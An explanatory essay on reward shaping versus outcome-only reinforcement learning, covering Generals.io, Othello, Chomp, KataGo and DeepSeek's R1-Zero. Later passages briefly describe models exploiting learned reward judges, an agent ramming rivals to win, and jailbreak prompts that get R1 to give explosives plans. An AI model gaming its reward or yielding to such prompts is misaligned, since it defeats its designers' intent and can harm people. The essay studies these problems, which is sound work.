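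These properties helped but were not enough. An earlier program, RLGO, also learned from self-play to predict the winner of Go games. It represented positions with small patterns of stones instead of a deep network, and Silver and colleagues report that it reached only a weak amateur level. Silver says that DeepMind's first attempts to learn Go entirely from self-play were unstable, and he attributes AlphaGo Zero's stability to its search, which improves the network's move choices before the network trains on them.

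## Agents trained with and without hand-made guidance

Generals.io is an online strategy game in which players spread across a grid and try to capture each other's base. Researchers at Charles University in Prague built two agents for it. The first, from 2025, learned from human games and intermediate rewards. The second, from 2026, learned only from wins and losses and became the stronger player. For the later agent, the researchers also compared training runs that differed only in whether they included an intermediate reward. The AlphaGo papers do not report this test for Go.

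### Generals.io with human games and shaping

In the two-player game, each player starts with one base on a map of up to 23 by 23 squares and sees only their own squares and the ones next to them. A base produces one unit every second turn. Every 50 turns, each ordinary square a player owns also gains a unit, so a player with more land soon has a larger army. Castles produce units as fast as a base does, but capturing one takes 40 to 50 units. A scoreboard shows both players' total land and army.

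Straka and Schmid (2025), in *Artificial Generals Intelligence*, first trained a network to imitate people. They had 347,000 recorded games but used only 16,320, most importantly those with at least one highly rated player, because the network played better when it learned from fewer, better games. They then improved it by self-play with a potential-based reward, using the potential

φ(s) = 0.3 φ_land(s) + 0.3 φ_army(s) + 0.4 φ_castle(s)

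Each term compares the agent's total of x (land, army or castles) with the enemy's:

φ_x(s) = log(x_agent / x_enemy) / log(max_ratio)

The constant max_ratio keeps each term between −1 and 1. If max_ratio were 4, holding twice as much land as the enemy would add 0.15 to the potential, and holding half as much would subtract 0.15.

To see what each part of the training contributed, Straka and Schmid added the parts one at a time and ran 2,000 games between each pair of agents. The agent with shaping beat the agent without it in 71.9% of games. The agent without shaping soon settled on gathering an army and attacking, which experienced players could fend off, while the agent with shaping built a material advantage and took fewer unnecessary risks. Potential-based shaping doesn't change which strategy is best, so the agents differed in which strategy they found in the time available.

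The shaped agent's 71.9% win rate against the unshaped agent probably overstates how much stronger it was in general. Against the network trained only to imitate people, the shaped agent won 73.6% of games and the unshaped agent won 68.8%. By the Elo formula, those results put the two agents about 40 points apart, while their games against each other suggest a gap of 163. The shaped agent may have been especially good at punishing the unshaped agent's reckless attacks.

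The final version also trained against a pool of three earlier versions of itself. It ranked among the top 25 players on the public ladder, but won only about 10% of its games against the top five players. It won 54.8% of 529 games against Human.exe, previously the strongest program for the game. Human.exe relies entirely on hand-written rules and algorithms.

### Generals.io with wins and losses alone

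The agent in *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (Straka, Lisý and Schmid, 2026) started from random weights and used no human games. It received 1 for a win, −1 for a loss, and 0 if the game reached 2,048 turns. Its self-play games averaged about 730 turns, so the reward usually came hundreds of moves after the decisions that earned it.

The researchers entered the agent on the public ladder from 8 April to 8 June 2026. It came first in all ten weekly standings that overlapped this period and won 946 of its 1,147 rated games. Counting some later games, it beat Mithraaaa, whom the community regards as the best player of all time, by 189 games to 67, and another top player, shimatetsu, by 32 to 18. Between equal players, a result at least as good as 32–18 would occur by luck about 3% of the time, and one as good as 189–67 almost never. The agent also beat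 its 2025 predecessor 22–1, losing only because of a connection failure.

A turn lasts half a second, so some of the agent's advantage over people may come from speed. Straka and Schmid, though, consider half a second enough time for people, who routinely enter moves in advance.

The ladder results show that an agent can become the best player of this game without human examples or intermediate rewards. Much else changed between the two agents, so the results don't establish that leaving out the examples and rewards made the agent stronger.

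| | 2025 agent | 2026 agent |
|---|---|---|
| Reward | Win or loss, plus shaping | Win or loss only |
| Human games | 16,320 | None |
| Network | Convolutional network | Transformer with 15 million parameters |
| Simulator speed | About 3,500 turns per second on a 12-core processor | Up to 42.8 million turns per second on one GPU |
| Main training run | 36 hours on one GPU | 7 days on four GPUs |

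The 2026 agent used almost 19 times as many GPU-hours. The new simulator reaches its top speed with random moves. In one training experiment, where a network chose the moves and learned from them, training ran at about 29,000 turns per second.

Straka and colleagues also improved the learning method in ways unrelated to human knowledge. They trained the network only on the quarter of moves with the largest estimated effect on the result, good or bad. In a 24-hour test, agents trained on a similar selection ended 150 to 250 Elo points above agents trained on every move. The agent also played with a running average of the network's weights instead of the latest ones, which added 65 Elo points on average over most of training and 32 at the end.

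### Human help that remained

The 2026 agent still relied on its designers' knowledge of the game. Its network received each position as 38 grids of numbers, several of which recorded things the agent could no longer see, such as where it had found castles, how large an enemy army it had last seen on each square, and how long ago. Two further inputs tracked the opponent's total land and army over the previous 512 turns, which can reveal whether a hidden opponent is expanding or holding back. The 2025 agent had simpler memory features, also chosen by people.

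The designers also controlled the starting positions. In a normal game, the bases are at least 17 steps apart, and an agent that moves at random hardly ever captures one at that distance. Straka and colleagues found that training on such maps from the start failed because the agent won too rarely to learn from its wins. They began instead with the bases only 2 to 6 steps apart. Whenever the agent won at least 60% of 512 test games against a randomly moving opponent, they increased the distance, first to 4–8 steps, then to 6–13, 11–17 and finally 17–28. AlphaGo Zero did not need such a curriculum, since even random play produces a winner in Go.

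The curriculum gives the agent early successes, which is also the main purpose of an intermediate reward. But the curriculum rewards only winning, and its last stage uses the distances of the real game, so training can remove habits that only work when the bases are close together. The curriculum also requires very little expertise, because the designer only has to know that a nearby base is easier to capture.

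### The same agent with and without shaping

To measure the effect of shaping by itself, Straka and colleagues trained eight agents with the same settings, a smaller network than the final agent's, and maps of 18 by 18 squares. Four received only the result of the game. The other four also received the change in this potential:

Φ(s) = 0.3 · clip(log(a/a′) / log 1.6) + 0.3 · clip(log(l/l′) / log 1.3)

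Here a and l are the agent's army and land, a′ and l′ are the opponent's, and clip keeps each term between −1 and 1. An agent with 20% more army and 10% more land than its opponent has a potential of about 0.23. The potential reaches its maximum of 0.6 when the agent leads by 60% in army and 30% in land, and it is zero once the game ends.

The shaped agents were behind on average for the first 1,500 training iterations. After 5,000 iterations, or about 24 hours, they led by 149 Elo points on average and won 75% of their games against the unshaped agents. After 10,000 iterations, or about 48 hours, they led by 93 points and won 65%.

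The results behind that final average varied widely. Straka and colleagues paired each shaped agent with an unshaped one that had the same random seed. Two pairs ended practically level, with differences of 2 and −1 points, while in the other two the shaped agent still led by 152 and 219 points. The average lead has a standard error of about 55 points, and with only four pairs, it isn't certain that shaping still helped after 48 hours.

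A shrinking Elo lead also doesn't always mean that the unshaped agents are catching up in training time. Suppose that an agent gains 100 points whenever its total training doubles, and that shaping puts it 1,000 iterations ahead. Its lead is then 32 points after 5,000 iterations and 15 after 10,000, even though the unshaped agent is still 1,000 iterations behind. If shaping instead made learning 25% faster throughout, the lead would stay at 32 points. The measured fall from 149 to 93 points lies between these two cases. The difference matters for long training runs because a fixed head start eventually becomes negligible.

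The final agent trained on about 15 times as many turns as these eight. Straka and colleagues expect the advantage of shaping to narrow further over such a long run, but they did not test this. All eight agents used the curriculum, so the experiment doesn't show whether shaping could have replaced it.

### Expert heuristics in Othello

Boeckx and Neyt (2026), in *Integrating Potential-Based Reward Shaping into AlphaZero*, tested expert advice in a program that searches before it moves. In Othello, players take turns placing discs and flip any enemy discs they trap in a line, and whoever has more discs at the end wins. The researchers combined seven heuristics into one potential:

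- the difference in the number of discs;
- the number of legal moves available;
- the number of empty squares next to enemy discs, which may become moves later;
- the corners a player holds;
- discs placed close to an empty corner, which can help the opponent take it;
- discs next to empty squares, which are easier to attack;
- secure edges connected to a corner.

The rules make it impossible to flip a disc in a corner. But the designer has to judge how much a corner matters compared with, say, three extra legal moves, and sets the weights in the potential accordingly.

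Boeckx and Neyt used the potential to change the search. Whenever the program evaluated a new position, it adjusted the network's estimate v:

v′ = v + 0.15 · [γΦ(new position) − Φ(previous position)]

With γ = 1, if the network gives a position a value of 0.10 and the potential has just risen from 0.2 to 0.6, the search uses 0.16. The formula resembles potential-based shaping, but the program does not add the bonus to the training reward, so the value network still learns to predict the actual result of the game. The bonus affects training only through the search, which visits the favoured moves more often and so trains the network to prefer them.

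The shaping theorem doesn't cover this method. The program adds only the difference for the last step to its estimate, so the bias toward positions that the heuristics score highly doesn't cancel out.

The researchers also trained a version whose network had to predict the potential as an auxiliary target. The weight of this target fell from 1.0 to 0.1 over the first 20 iterations. They counted how many training iterations each version needed to win 75% of its games against level 30 of Edax, a strong Othello program. They switched off all the heuristics during these test games.

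Changing only the search gave slightly worse results than standard AlphaZero. The auxiliary target alone sometimes helped a little. Only combining the two was consistently better, and the advantage shrank when the program ran more simulations per move during training. Boeckx and Neyt think a deeper search finds good strategies without advice. They call their study an initial assessment and suggest that future work add the shaping to the game result itself, which would be closer to a test of intermediate rewards.

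### Guidance from an exact solver

In Othello, nobody can tell whether the heuristics made the program play worse because they were wrong or because it didn't need them. Connect Four and Chomp avoid this problem because a computer can calculate the best moves exactly. In Connect Four, players drop discs into a grid of seven columns and try to line up four. In Chomp, players take turns choosing a square on a rectangular board and removing it and everything below it and to its right. The player who takes the top-left square loses.

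Kong, Ram and Yu (2026), in *AlphaZero in Sparsely Rewarded Games*, compared a standard AlphaZero program with one that also learned from an exact solver. The second program played and searched in the same way, but its loss had an extra term:

L = L_policy + L_value + λL_aux

The term L_aux is smallest when the network assigns nearly all its probability to the moves the solver rates best, and λ sets its weight. The table shows how often each program chose one of those moves in 60 games against itself and in positions that the researchers created with random moves.

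| Game | Training | Best moves chosen | Games without a mistake | Best moves in random positions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Connect Four | Outcome only | 78.5% | 0 of 60 | 33 of 56 |
| Connect Four | With solver | 84.9% | 0 of 60 | 43 of 56 |
| Chomp, 9×10 | Outcome only | 60.9% | 0 of 60 | 17 of 34 |
| Chomp, 9×10 | With solver | 94.8% | 34 of 60 | 34 of 34 |
| Chomp, 10×11 | Outcome only | 47.4% | 0 of 60 | 14 of 35 |
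| Chomp, 10×11 | With solver | 100% | 60 of 60 | 29 of 35 |

The Connect Four solver ranks the fastest win highest, so a slower winning move counts as a mistake. By this strict standard, the outcome-only program usually made its first mistake by about the second move. With the solver's help, the first mistake came around the sixth.

In Chomp, the outcome-only program did well on square boards, where the first player can win by leaving one row and one column of equal length and then copying the opponent's moves. The program played this strategy perfectly in the sample games on 9×9 and 10×10 boards. On the rectangular boards, which have no such simple pattern, it missed the winning move about half the time.

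Kong and colleagues suspect that the standard training signal is too weak for perfect play. One possible reason is that a player can win from a losing position when the opponent fails to take advantage. If this happens in training, the value network learns to rate the losing position as good. In the Connect Four test games, players trained only on the outcome won from 117 of 814 positions (14%) that the solver had rated as lost.

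However, each program played only 14,000 training games of Connect Four or 7,000 of Chomp, compared with AlphaGo Zero's millions of games of Go. The outcome-only programs might have come much closer to the solver with more training.

Correct guidance improved play in Chomp. The network was evidently capable of playing the 10×11 game perfectly from the start, but it did not learn this from results and search alone. Expert opinion may be wrong, so we can't expect the same improvement from it. The experiment also differs from most practical problems because the designer already has a program that plays perfectly. No such program exists for Go on a full-sized board.

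### KataGo's extra targets

A designer can give a Go program correct information without solving the game. At the end of each training game, KataGo records the final score and which player owns each point on the board, and its network learns to predict both. People chose what the network predicts, but the correct answers come from the finished game. These predictions are auxiliary targets, so the network gets no reward for owning more territory.

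*Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go* explains why the targets help. If the program loses because it misjudged a group of stones in one corner, the result alone indicates only that something on the board was worse than expected. The ownership target shows which points the network got wrong, so training can correct its judgement of that corner. On a full-sized board, a single game provides 361 ownership values, one for each point, in addition to the result.

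Wu removed KataGo's main additions one at a time and trained each reduced version for about two days. The last column shows how many times as much training each reduced version needed to reach the same strength as the full program, so a factor of 1.65 means 65% more training.

| Addition removed | Type | Elo points lost | Training factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Using a full search on some moves and a quick one on the rest | General | 87 | 1.37 |
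| Forcing the search to try unlikely moves, then leaving the wasted visits out of training | General | 53 | 1.25 |
| Network layers that summarise the whole board | General | 176 | 1.60 |
| Predicting the opponent's next move | General | 74 | 1.30 |
| Predicting ownership and the final score | Go-specific | 190 | 1.65 |
| Handcrafted Go features and small shortcuts for ending games | Go-specific | 161 | 1.55 |

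The handcrafted features include ladders and the number of *liberties*, the empty points next to a group of stones. If the savings multiply, the four general methods make training about 3.6 times as efficient and the two Go-specific ones about 2.6 times, for a combined factor of 9.1. The general methods contribute more, but the Go-specific ones still cut the training needed by well over half.

KataGo's overall saving was even larger, as it overtook ELF OpenGo, Facebook's reproduction of AlphaZero, with about a fiftieth of the computation. It trained for 19 days on at most 28 GPUs, while Facebook used 2,000 GPUs for about two weeks. Wu thinks that the figure of 9.1 is too low, because several of the methods were becoming more useful as the two-day runs went on, and that differences in software and hardware explain some of the remaining gap.

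KataGo is still in development, and it still predicts score and territory. Volunteers have been training it since November 2020, and its website lists more than 95 million training games from this effort. In July 2026, the developers released the first version that supports transformer networks, which are stronger and more efficient than the earlier networks.

That same month, the world's top-ranked player, Shin Jin-seo, beat KataGo 2–1 in a two-stone handicap match. According to 信報財經新聞's *AI大戰丨圍棋世一逆轉擊敗AI KataGo 奪逾百萬獎金* (2026), a Hong Kong news report, Shin began the deciding game with an 18.5-point lead and won by 11.5. Shin had five hours of thinking time, while KataGo had to move within 20 seconds.

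### When the advantage shrinks

In Generals.io and Othello, the advantage from guidance shrank as the agent trained for longer or searched more deeply, probably because the agent could learn the same things by itself. The shaping reward in Generals.io encourages an agent to gain land and build a large army, but an agent without this reward will also learn that these help it win if it plays enough games. OpenAI's Dota 2 experiments were too short to show whether the advantage would shrink in that game too.

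KataGo's ownership and score targets, by contrast, were still helping at the end of the two-day runs, when the program was about as strong as a human professional. These targets add new information about every game, however much the network has already learned, whereas a shaping reward gives the same guidance throughout training.

The evidence for a shrinking advantage therefore comes from only two games, and the experiments measured different things. The Othello researchers varied the amount of search but not the training reward. The Generals.io researchers changed the reward, but they had only four pairs of agents, and two of those pairs account for the whole remaining lead. Their rewards were also sensible, so the experiment measures what an agent loses without good guidance, not how much a mistaken reward would hold it back.

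## From Go to other tasks: the argument for removing human knowledge

Richard Sutton's textbook with Barto warns against rewarding a chess program for captures. His *The Bitter Lesson* (2019) makes a much broader case against building human knowledge into AI, drawing on the history of the field. The chess program that beat world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997 relied on massive search, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to use human understanding of the game. Go followed the same pattern about 20 years later. In speech recognition, statistical methods beat systems with built-in knowledge of words, speech sounds and the human vocal tract.

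Sutton sees the same sequence each time. Researchers build in what they know, which always helps at first, but later progress levels off, and the built-in knowledge can even hold it back. The breakthrough eventually comes from search and learning, which keep improving as computation gets cheaper.

KataGo's Go-specific methods made its training about 2.6 times as efficient. In *对话强化学习之父萨顿* (金, 2026), an interview with Chinese reporters, Sutton says that computing power has doubled every 18 months for decades. At that rate, a program without those methods could make up the difference in about two years. But KataGo would benefit from cheaper computation too, so the falling price makes human knowledge less necessary without making it harmful.

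Sutton gives two reasons for thinking that built-in human knowledge holds programs back. Researchers who spend time adding knowledge have less time to work on general methods, and the additions complicate programs in ways that make them worse at using more computation. Sutton accepts that the two approaches need not conflict, but says that they usually do in practice. His evidence is a set of historical cases in which much else changed besides the amount of human knowledge, as it did between AlphaGo Lee and AlphaGo Zero.

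### Rewards that come from the world

*Welcome to the Era of Experience* (Silver and Sutton, 2025) extends the argument of *The Bitter Lesson* from methods to rewards. Companies usually train language models on human text and then reward them for answers that people prefer. Silver and Sutton object that the human rater judges an action before anyone has seen its consequences. If the rater underestimates a good strategy, the agent can't discover it, which limits its performance. Expert bias in a game reward causes the same problem.

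"Welcome to the Era of Experience" proposes *grounded* rewards, which measure the consequences of the agent's actions. An expert who judges a cake by its recipe is prejudging it, whereas a person who eats the cake and says it was tasty provides a grounded reward. A tutoring program could learn from its students' exam results, and a materials-design program could learn from measurements of the materials' strength. The paper's main example of success is AlphaProof, a DeepMind program that writes formal mathematical proofs. It started with about 100,000 human proofs and then generated a hundred million more by working with a proof checker.

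A grounded reward can still be for something other than the final goal. For a user who wants to get fitter, Silver and Sutton suggest combining heart rate, hours of sleep and steps taken. These are real measurements, so an expert doesn't have to judge each action, but someone still has to choose what to measure. They choose these measurements because they tend to accompany fitness, much as captures tend to accompany winning at chess. An agent rewarded for steps might encourage a user with an injured knee to keep walking.

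Silver and Sutton's answer is to let the reward change. A neural network would select and combine measurements to suit the user's goal, then correct its choices based on how satisfied the user was. The blog post *Experience Is More Than Reward* objects that they don't explain how this would work, for example which measurement should count for more when two conflict.

Both men now run companies based on these ideas. Silver's Ineffable Intelligence raised $1.1 billion in April 2026, as Kahn reports in *Ineffable Intelligence adds six "cofounders"* (2026). According to its investors Sonya Huang and Alfred Lin, in *Partnering with Ineffable Intelligence*, the company aims to build a system that discovers all knowledge through its own experience, with no pre-training. Sutton co-founded Oak Lab in July 2026. That month he expressed some disappointment with the previous eight years, in which the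 industry turned to human data after AlphaGo and AlphaZero had shown what programs could learn from simulated experience.

Sutton still wants agents to have intermediate goals. 胡 (2026), in *图灵奖得主理查德·萨顿：AI要像婴儿般自主进化*, reports on Sutton's talk about OaK, a design in which the agent sets its own subproblems and learns skills to solve them. Sutton acknowledged that OaK can't be built yet. In the interview, he also suggested rewarding an agent for its own progress in learning. Like the reward for new squares in Pokémon Red, this would encourage exploration without telling the agent how to do the task.

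### What AlphaGo Zero still had built in

The psychologist Gary Marcus disputes that AlphaGo Zero shows the power of learning from nothing. Marcus (2018), in *Innateness, AlphaZero, and Artificial Intelligence*, describes what any person, animal or machine can do as a function of four things:

cognition = f(a, r, k, e)

Here a stands for built-in algorithms, r for built-in ways of representing the world, k for built-in knowledge and e for experience. A blank slate would have no r or k and almost no a. DeepMind acknowledged building in the rules and the board. Marcus points out that its programmers also supplied tree search and convolution, a network design that checks every part of the board for the same pattern.

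Marcus compares AlphaGo Zero with DeepMind's earlier Atari program, which came closer to a blank slate. It received the screen image, the score and the possible joystick moves, but no rules and no tree search. Marcus suspects the Atari program would have failed at Go and infers that AlphaGo Zero owed part of its strength to its extra structure. Marcus did not test this, but DeepMind's ratings support the inference, since AlphaGo Zero was far weaker without search.

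Sutton would agree that search was essential, and his disagreement with Marcus is partly about what to call it. Marcus counts tree search as innate structure because people put it there, while Sutton counts it as a general method because it improves with more computation. Tree search doesn't specify which Go positions are good. Marcus's argument therefore supports giving an agent useful structure, but it has little bearing on whether to reward captures.

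Marcus also argued that DeepMind would probably need more built-in machinery to handle both Atari and board games. DeepMind's MuZero, which Silver and Sutton cite, later learned Atari games, Go, chess and shogi with one design. It looked ahead with a learned model rather than supplied rules, though it still used tree search.

Marcus also argues that if a small set of built-in parts is enough for one kind of task, such as Go, we can expect it to work for similar tasks, but with less confidence the more they differ. AlphaZero's games have two players, no chance and no hidden information, and losing them does no harm. Marcus gives a baby ibex on a cliff as an example of a learner that failure can harm. It is better off being born with some ability to climb than having to learn from its falls.

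### Tasks without exact rules or a clear winner

*Agent Learning via Early Experience* (2025) contrasts Go, which has well-defined rewards, with the tasks of language agents, which often have no reliable reward. *Echo* (2026) makes a similar point about agents in digital workspaces. An agent can draft many proposals and see how each one changes the workspace, but no program can check whether a change achieved what the user wanted.

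Simulation is another obstacle. AlphaGo Zero played 4.9 million games in its three-day run, about 19 per second. If one attempt at a real task took a day, a thousand robots working in parallel would take more than 13 years to make that many attempts. Sutton doesn't think better simulators will solve this. Sequoia Capital's podcast interview *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed* summarises the view of Oak Lab's founders that the world is far more complex than any simulator and that relying on synthetic data is "a big mistake". They want agents to learn continually from the real world. AlphaGo Zero's training games were also synthetic data, but its simulation of Go was exact.

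Rogers (2026) argues in *The human knowledge loophole in the 'bitter lesson' for LLMs* that language models can't avoid depending on people, because human knowledge is a large part of what they have to represent. A program can generate more examples of what a summary looks like, but it can't generate the facts. Rogers suggests that language models work because of the scale of human data as well as computation. Sutton also denies that language models follow the Bitter Lesson, but he argues in *Richard Sutton* (Dwarkesh Podcast) that they are a dead end because they can't learn on the job.

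### A language model rewarded for its final answers

The closest parallel to AlphaGo Zero among language models is R1-Zero, which DeepSeek described in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). R1-Zero learned to solve mathematics, programming and logic problems without first imitating worked solutions. DeepSeek skipped imitation because it suspected that human reasoning patterns would limit what the model explored.

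A simple program checked each final answer against the known solution or ran the model's code on a set of tests. The model received a second reward, with the same weight, for putting its reasoning in a marked section. No reward depended on what the reasoning contained.

For every question, the model wrote 16 answers. The training method then compared each answer's reward r with the rewards of the whole group:

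A = (r − mean) / standard deviation

If 4 of the 16 answers are correct, then ignoring the reward for format, the mean is 0.25, and each correct answer gets a score of about 1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. Training makes answers with positive scores more likely and those with negative scores less likely. As in the first AlphaGo's self-play stage, a mistaken step in a correct answer gets the same credit as the steps that solved the problem. The group average serves the same purpose as the value estimate that DeepMind subtracted on its second pass.

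If all 16 answers are wrong, they all get the same reward and the model learns nothing from them, so it needs some early successes. R1-Zero began by answering 15.6% of questions correctly on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics contest. If a model has a 15.6% chance of solving a given question, at least one of its 16 answers will be right 93% of the time. If its chance is one in 100,000, it will need about 6,250 groups of 16 answers for each success.

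Unlike AlphaGo Zero, which could learn from random play, R1-Zero depended on human writing for its early successes. DeepSeek started from a model trained on 14.8 trillion tokens (words or parts of words), mostly Chinese and English text. DeepSeek says that this training lets the model produce plausible solutions for reinforcement learning to select from. In its reliance on human data, R1-Zero resembles AlphaGo Master more than AlphaGo Zero. The training text also included many web pages with answers written by OpenAI's models, so R1-Zero may have picked up some reasoning habits from those models.

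By the end of training, R1-Zero solved 77.9% of the AIME problems, or 86.7% if it gave the most common of 16 answers. It had also learned to write longer solutions, check its work and try other approaches, although nobody had rewarded it for doing so.

### Putting some human guidance back

R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and sometimes switched between English and Chinese. For its successor, R1, DeepSeek therefore began by training the model on several thousand examples of conversational, human-like reasoning. During reinforcement learning, it added a reward equal to the share of words in the target language. DeepSeek found in tests that this reward made the model slightly worse at its tasks, but kept it because people preferred the result. R1 then went through another round of training on examples and another of reinforcement learning.

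The table shows the percentage of problems each version solved, or of instructions it followed.

| Test | R1-Zero | R1 after the first examples | R1 after the first reinforcement learning | Final R1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (mathematics) | 77.9 | 59.0 | 74.0 | 79.8 |
| CNMO 2024 (Chinese mathematics olympiad) | 88.1 | 58.0 | 73.9 | 78.8 |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 75.8 | 66.1 | 70.7 | 71.5 |
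| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 50.0 | 57.5 | 63.5 | 65.9 |
| IF-Eval (following instructions) | 46.6 | 71.7 | 72.0 | 83.3 |

The final R1 was much better than R1-Zero at programming and following instructions, but it scored 9.3 points lower on the Chinese olympiad and 4.3 points lower in science. Human-like reasoning may have hurt its performance on hard problems, as Silver and Sutton would predict. But R1 was slightly ahead on the AIME, and the two models differed in the amount and kind of training, so the table doesn't isolate the effect of the human examples.

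### Rewarding each step of a solution

DeepSeek could have rewarded R1-Zero for good steps as well as correct answers. The usual way is to use a *process reward model*, a second neural network that scores each step of a solution. *DeepSeek-R1* gives two reasons for not using one. During long training, a model tends to find ways to get high scores from such a network without reasoning well. Retraining the network to prevent this takes a lot of computation and complicates training.

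Even a small error rate in the judge can matter, because R1-Zero's training used about 5.3 million answers. If half of them were wrong and the judge approved one in a thousand of those, training would reinforce about 2,700 bad answers. The features that led to those approvals would then become more common, and so would the judge's mistakes.

DeepSeek's objection applies equally to a network that judges only the final answer, and the company avoided both kinds of network for reasoning tasks. The objection therefore supports fixed checks over learned judges, but it doesn't show that rewarding steps is worse than rewarding outcomes. In formal mathematics, a proof checker can verify every step without a learned judge. But valid steps aren't always useful, and a model that earned a point for each one could pile up true statements unrelated to the theorem, much as the agent kept returning to its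 checkpoint.

### A blind spot in superhuman Go programs

Go programs that learn from self-play can be vulnerable to opponents trained specifically to beat them. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained such opponents against KataGo. The opponents do not play Go well, but they won more than 97% of games against KataGo at superhuman settings by inducing serious blunders. In the best-known version, the *cyclic attack*, KataGo fails to detect that the opponent can capture a closed ring of its stones.

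These opponents can reliably beat KataGo without being stronger overall, as in rock-paper-scissors. The attack also worked against other superhuman Go programs without further training, and human experts learned to use it without a computer's help.

The weakness has been hard to remove. Wang and colleagues found that it persisted in versions of KataGo trained to resist the attack. *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024) tested three defences. One replaced KataGo's convolutional network with a transformer, in case convolution caused the weakness. All three defended programs were still vulnerable to cyclic attacks.

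A lack of human knowledge may not explain KataGo's mistake, even though people can see and punish it. KataGo uses handcrafted Go features, so it has more human knowledge built in than AlphaGo Zero. Human games might not have helped much either, since strong players rarely let such positions arise. Models trained on vast amounts of human data have comparable weaknesses. For example, DeepSeek warns that carefully written prompts can get R1 to produce plans for making explosives.

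Self-play may explain the weakness better than a lack of human knowledge does. KataGo trains against opponents much like itself, which rarely try a strategy that would fail against most good players. To find out whether human knowledge matters, researchers could train two copies of a program, one starting from human games and one from random play, and use the same amount of computation to attack each. Without such a test, the evidence doesn't show that human knowledge would have prevented the weakness.

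KataGo was trained to win, and the attackers beat it under the rules of Go, so its losses were not caused by a faulty reward. An agent rewarded for the right outcome can still fail badly in situations it rarely encountered in training.

### Goals, limits and alignment

Removing intermediate rewards removes the designer's beliefs about how to reach a goal, but the result depends entirely on how the designer measures the goal. The rules of Go define winning, and a mathematics problem can have a known answer, but for most tasks people have to write the measure themselves. An agent that searches freely for ways to score well on the measure will also find mistakes in it. This is part of the problem of *alignment*, which is getting AI systems to do what people want.

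DeepSeek faced this problem when it trained R1 to be helpful. No simple program can check whether a piece of writing is good, so DeepSeek trained a network to judge helpfulness, using 66,000 pairs of answers that another of its models had compared. In the last stage of reinforcement learning, it used rewards of this kind for only the final 400 of 1,700 steps, because longer training with them could teach R1 to exploit the network that judged it.

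Some intermediate rewards also limit how an agent may reach its goal. Suppose a racing agent wins 60% of its races if it drives fairly and 65% if it rams one rival in each race. An agent rewarded 1 for a win and 0 for a loss will ram. A penalty of more than 0.05 for ramming makes it drive fairly instead, and a designer who values fair driving will accept the lost wins. Potential-based shaping can't impose this limit, because ramming would remain the best strategy.

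In Go, the rules set both the goal and the limits on how to reach it, since a program can't make an illegal move. Outside games, harmful actions are often possible and sometimes effective. A designer who removes every intermediate reward to avoid expert bias may also remove the only penalty for those actions. The designer could subtract the same penalty at the end of the task instead, but the agent would find it harder to learn which action caused it.

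A designer can tell a limit from advice by asking whether they would still want the behaviour if it made the agent less successful. For fair driving, the answer may well be yes. A poker expert who penalised huge bets would probably drop the penalty after learning that such bets win money.

DeepSeek treated R1's goals and limits differently. It judged helpfulness only on the final summary, to interfere as little as possible with the reasoning, but judged safety on the whole response, including the reasoning.

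Silver and Sutton hope that people can correct a bad reward while the agent is learning. In their example, an agent told to make paperclips would have its reward changed at signs of human concern, long before it used up the Earth's resources. They acknowledge that this doesn't guarantee alignment. They also warn that agents acting alone for long periods give people fewer chances to intervene, and that agents which move away from human ways of thinking may be harder to understand. Both problems make it harder to notice a bad reward in time. R1-Zero's reasoning, which mixed languages, was a mild example of the second.
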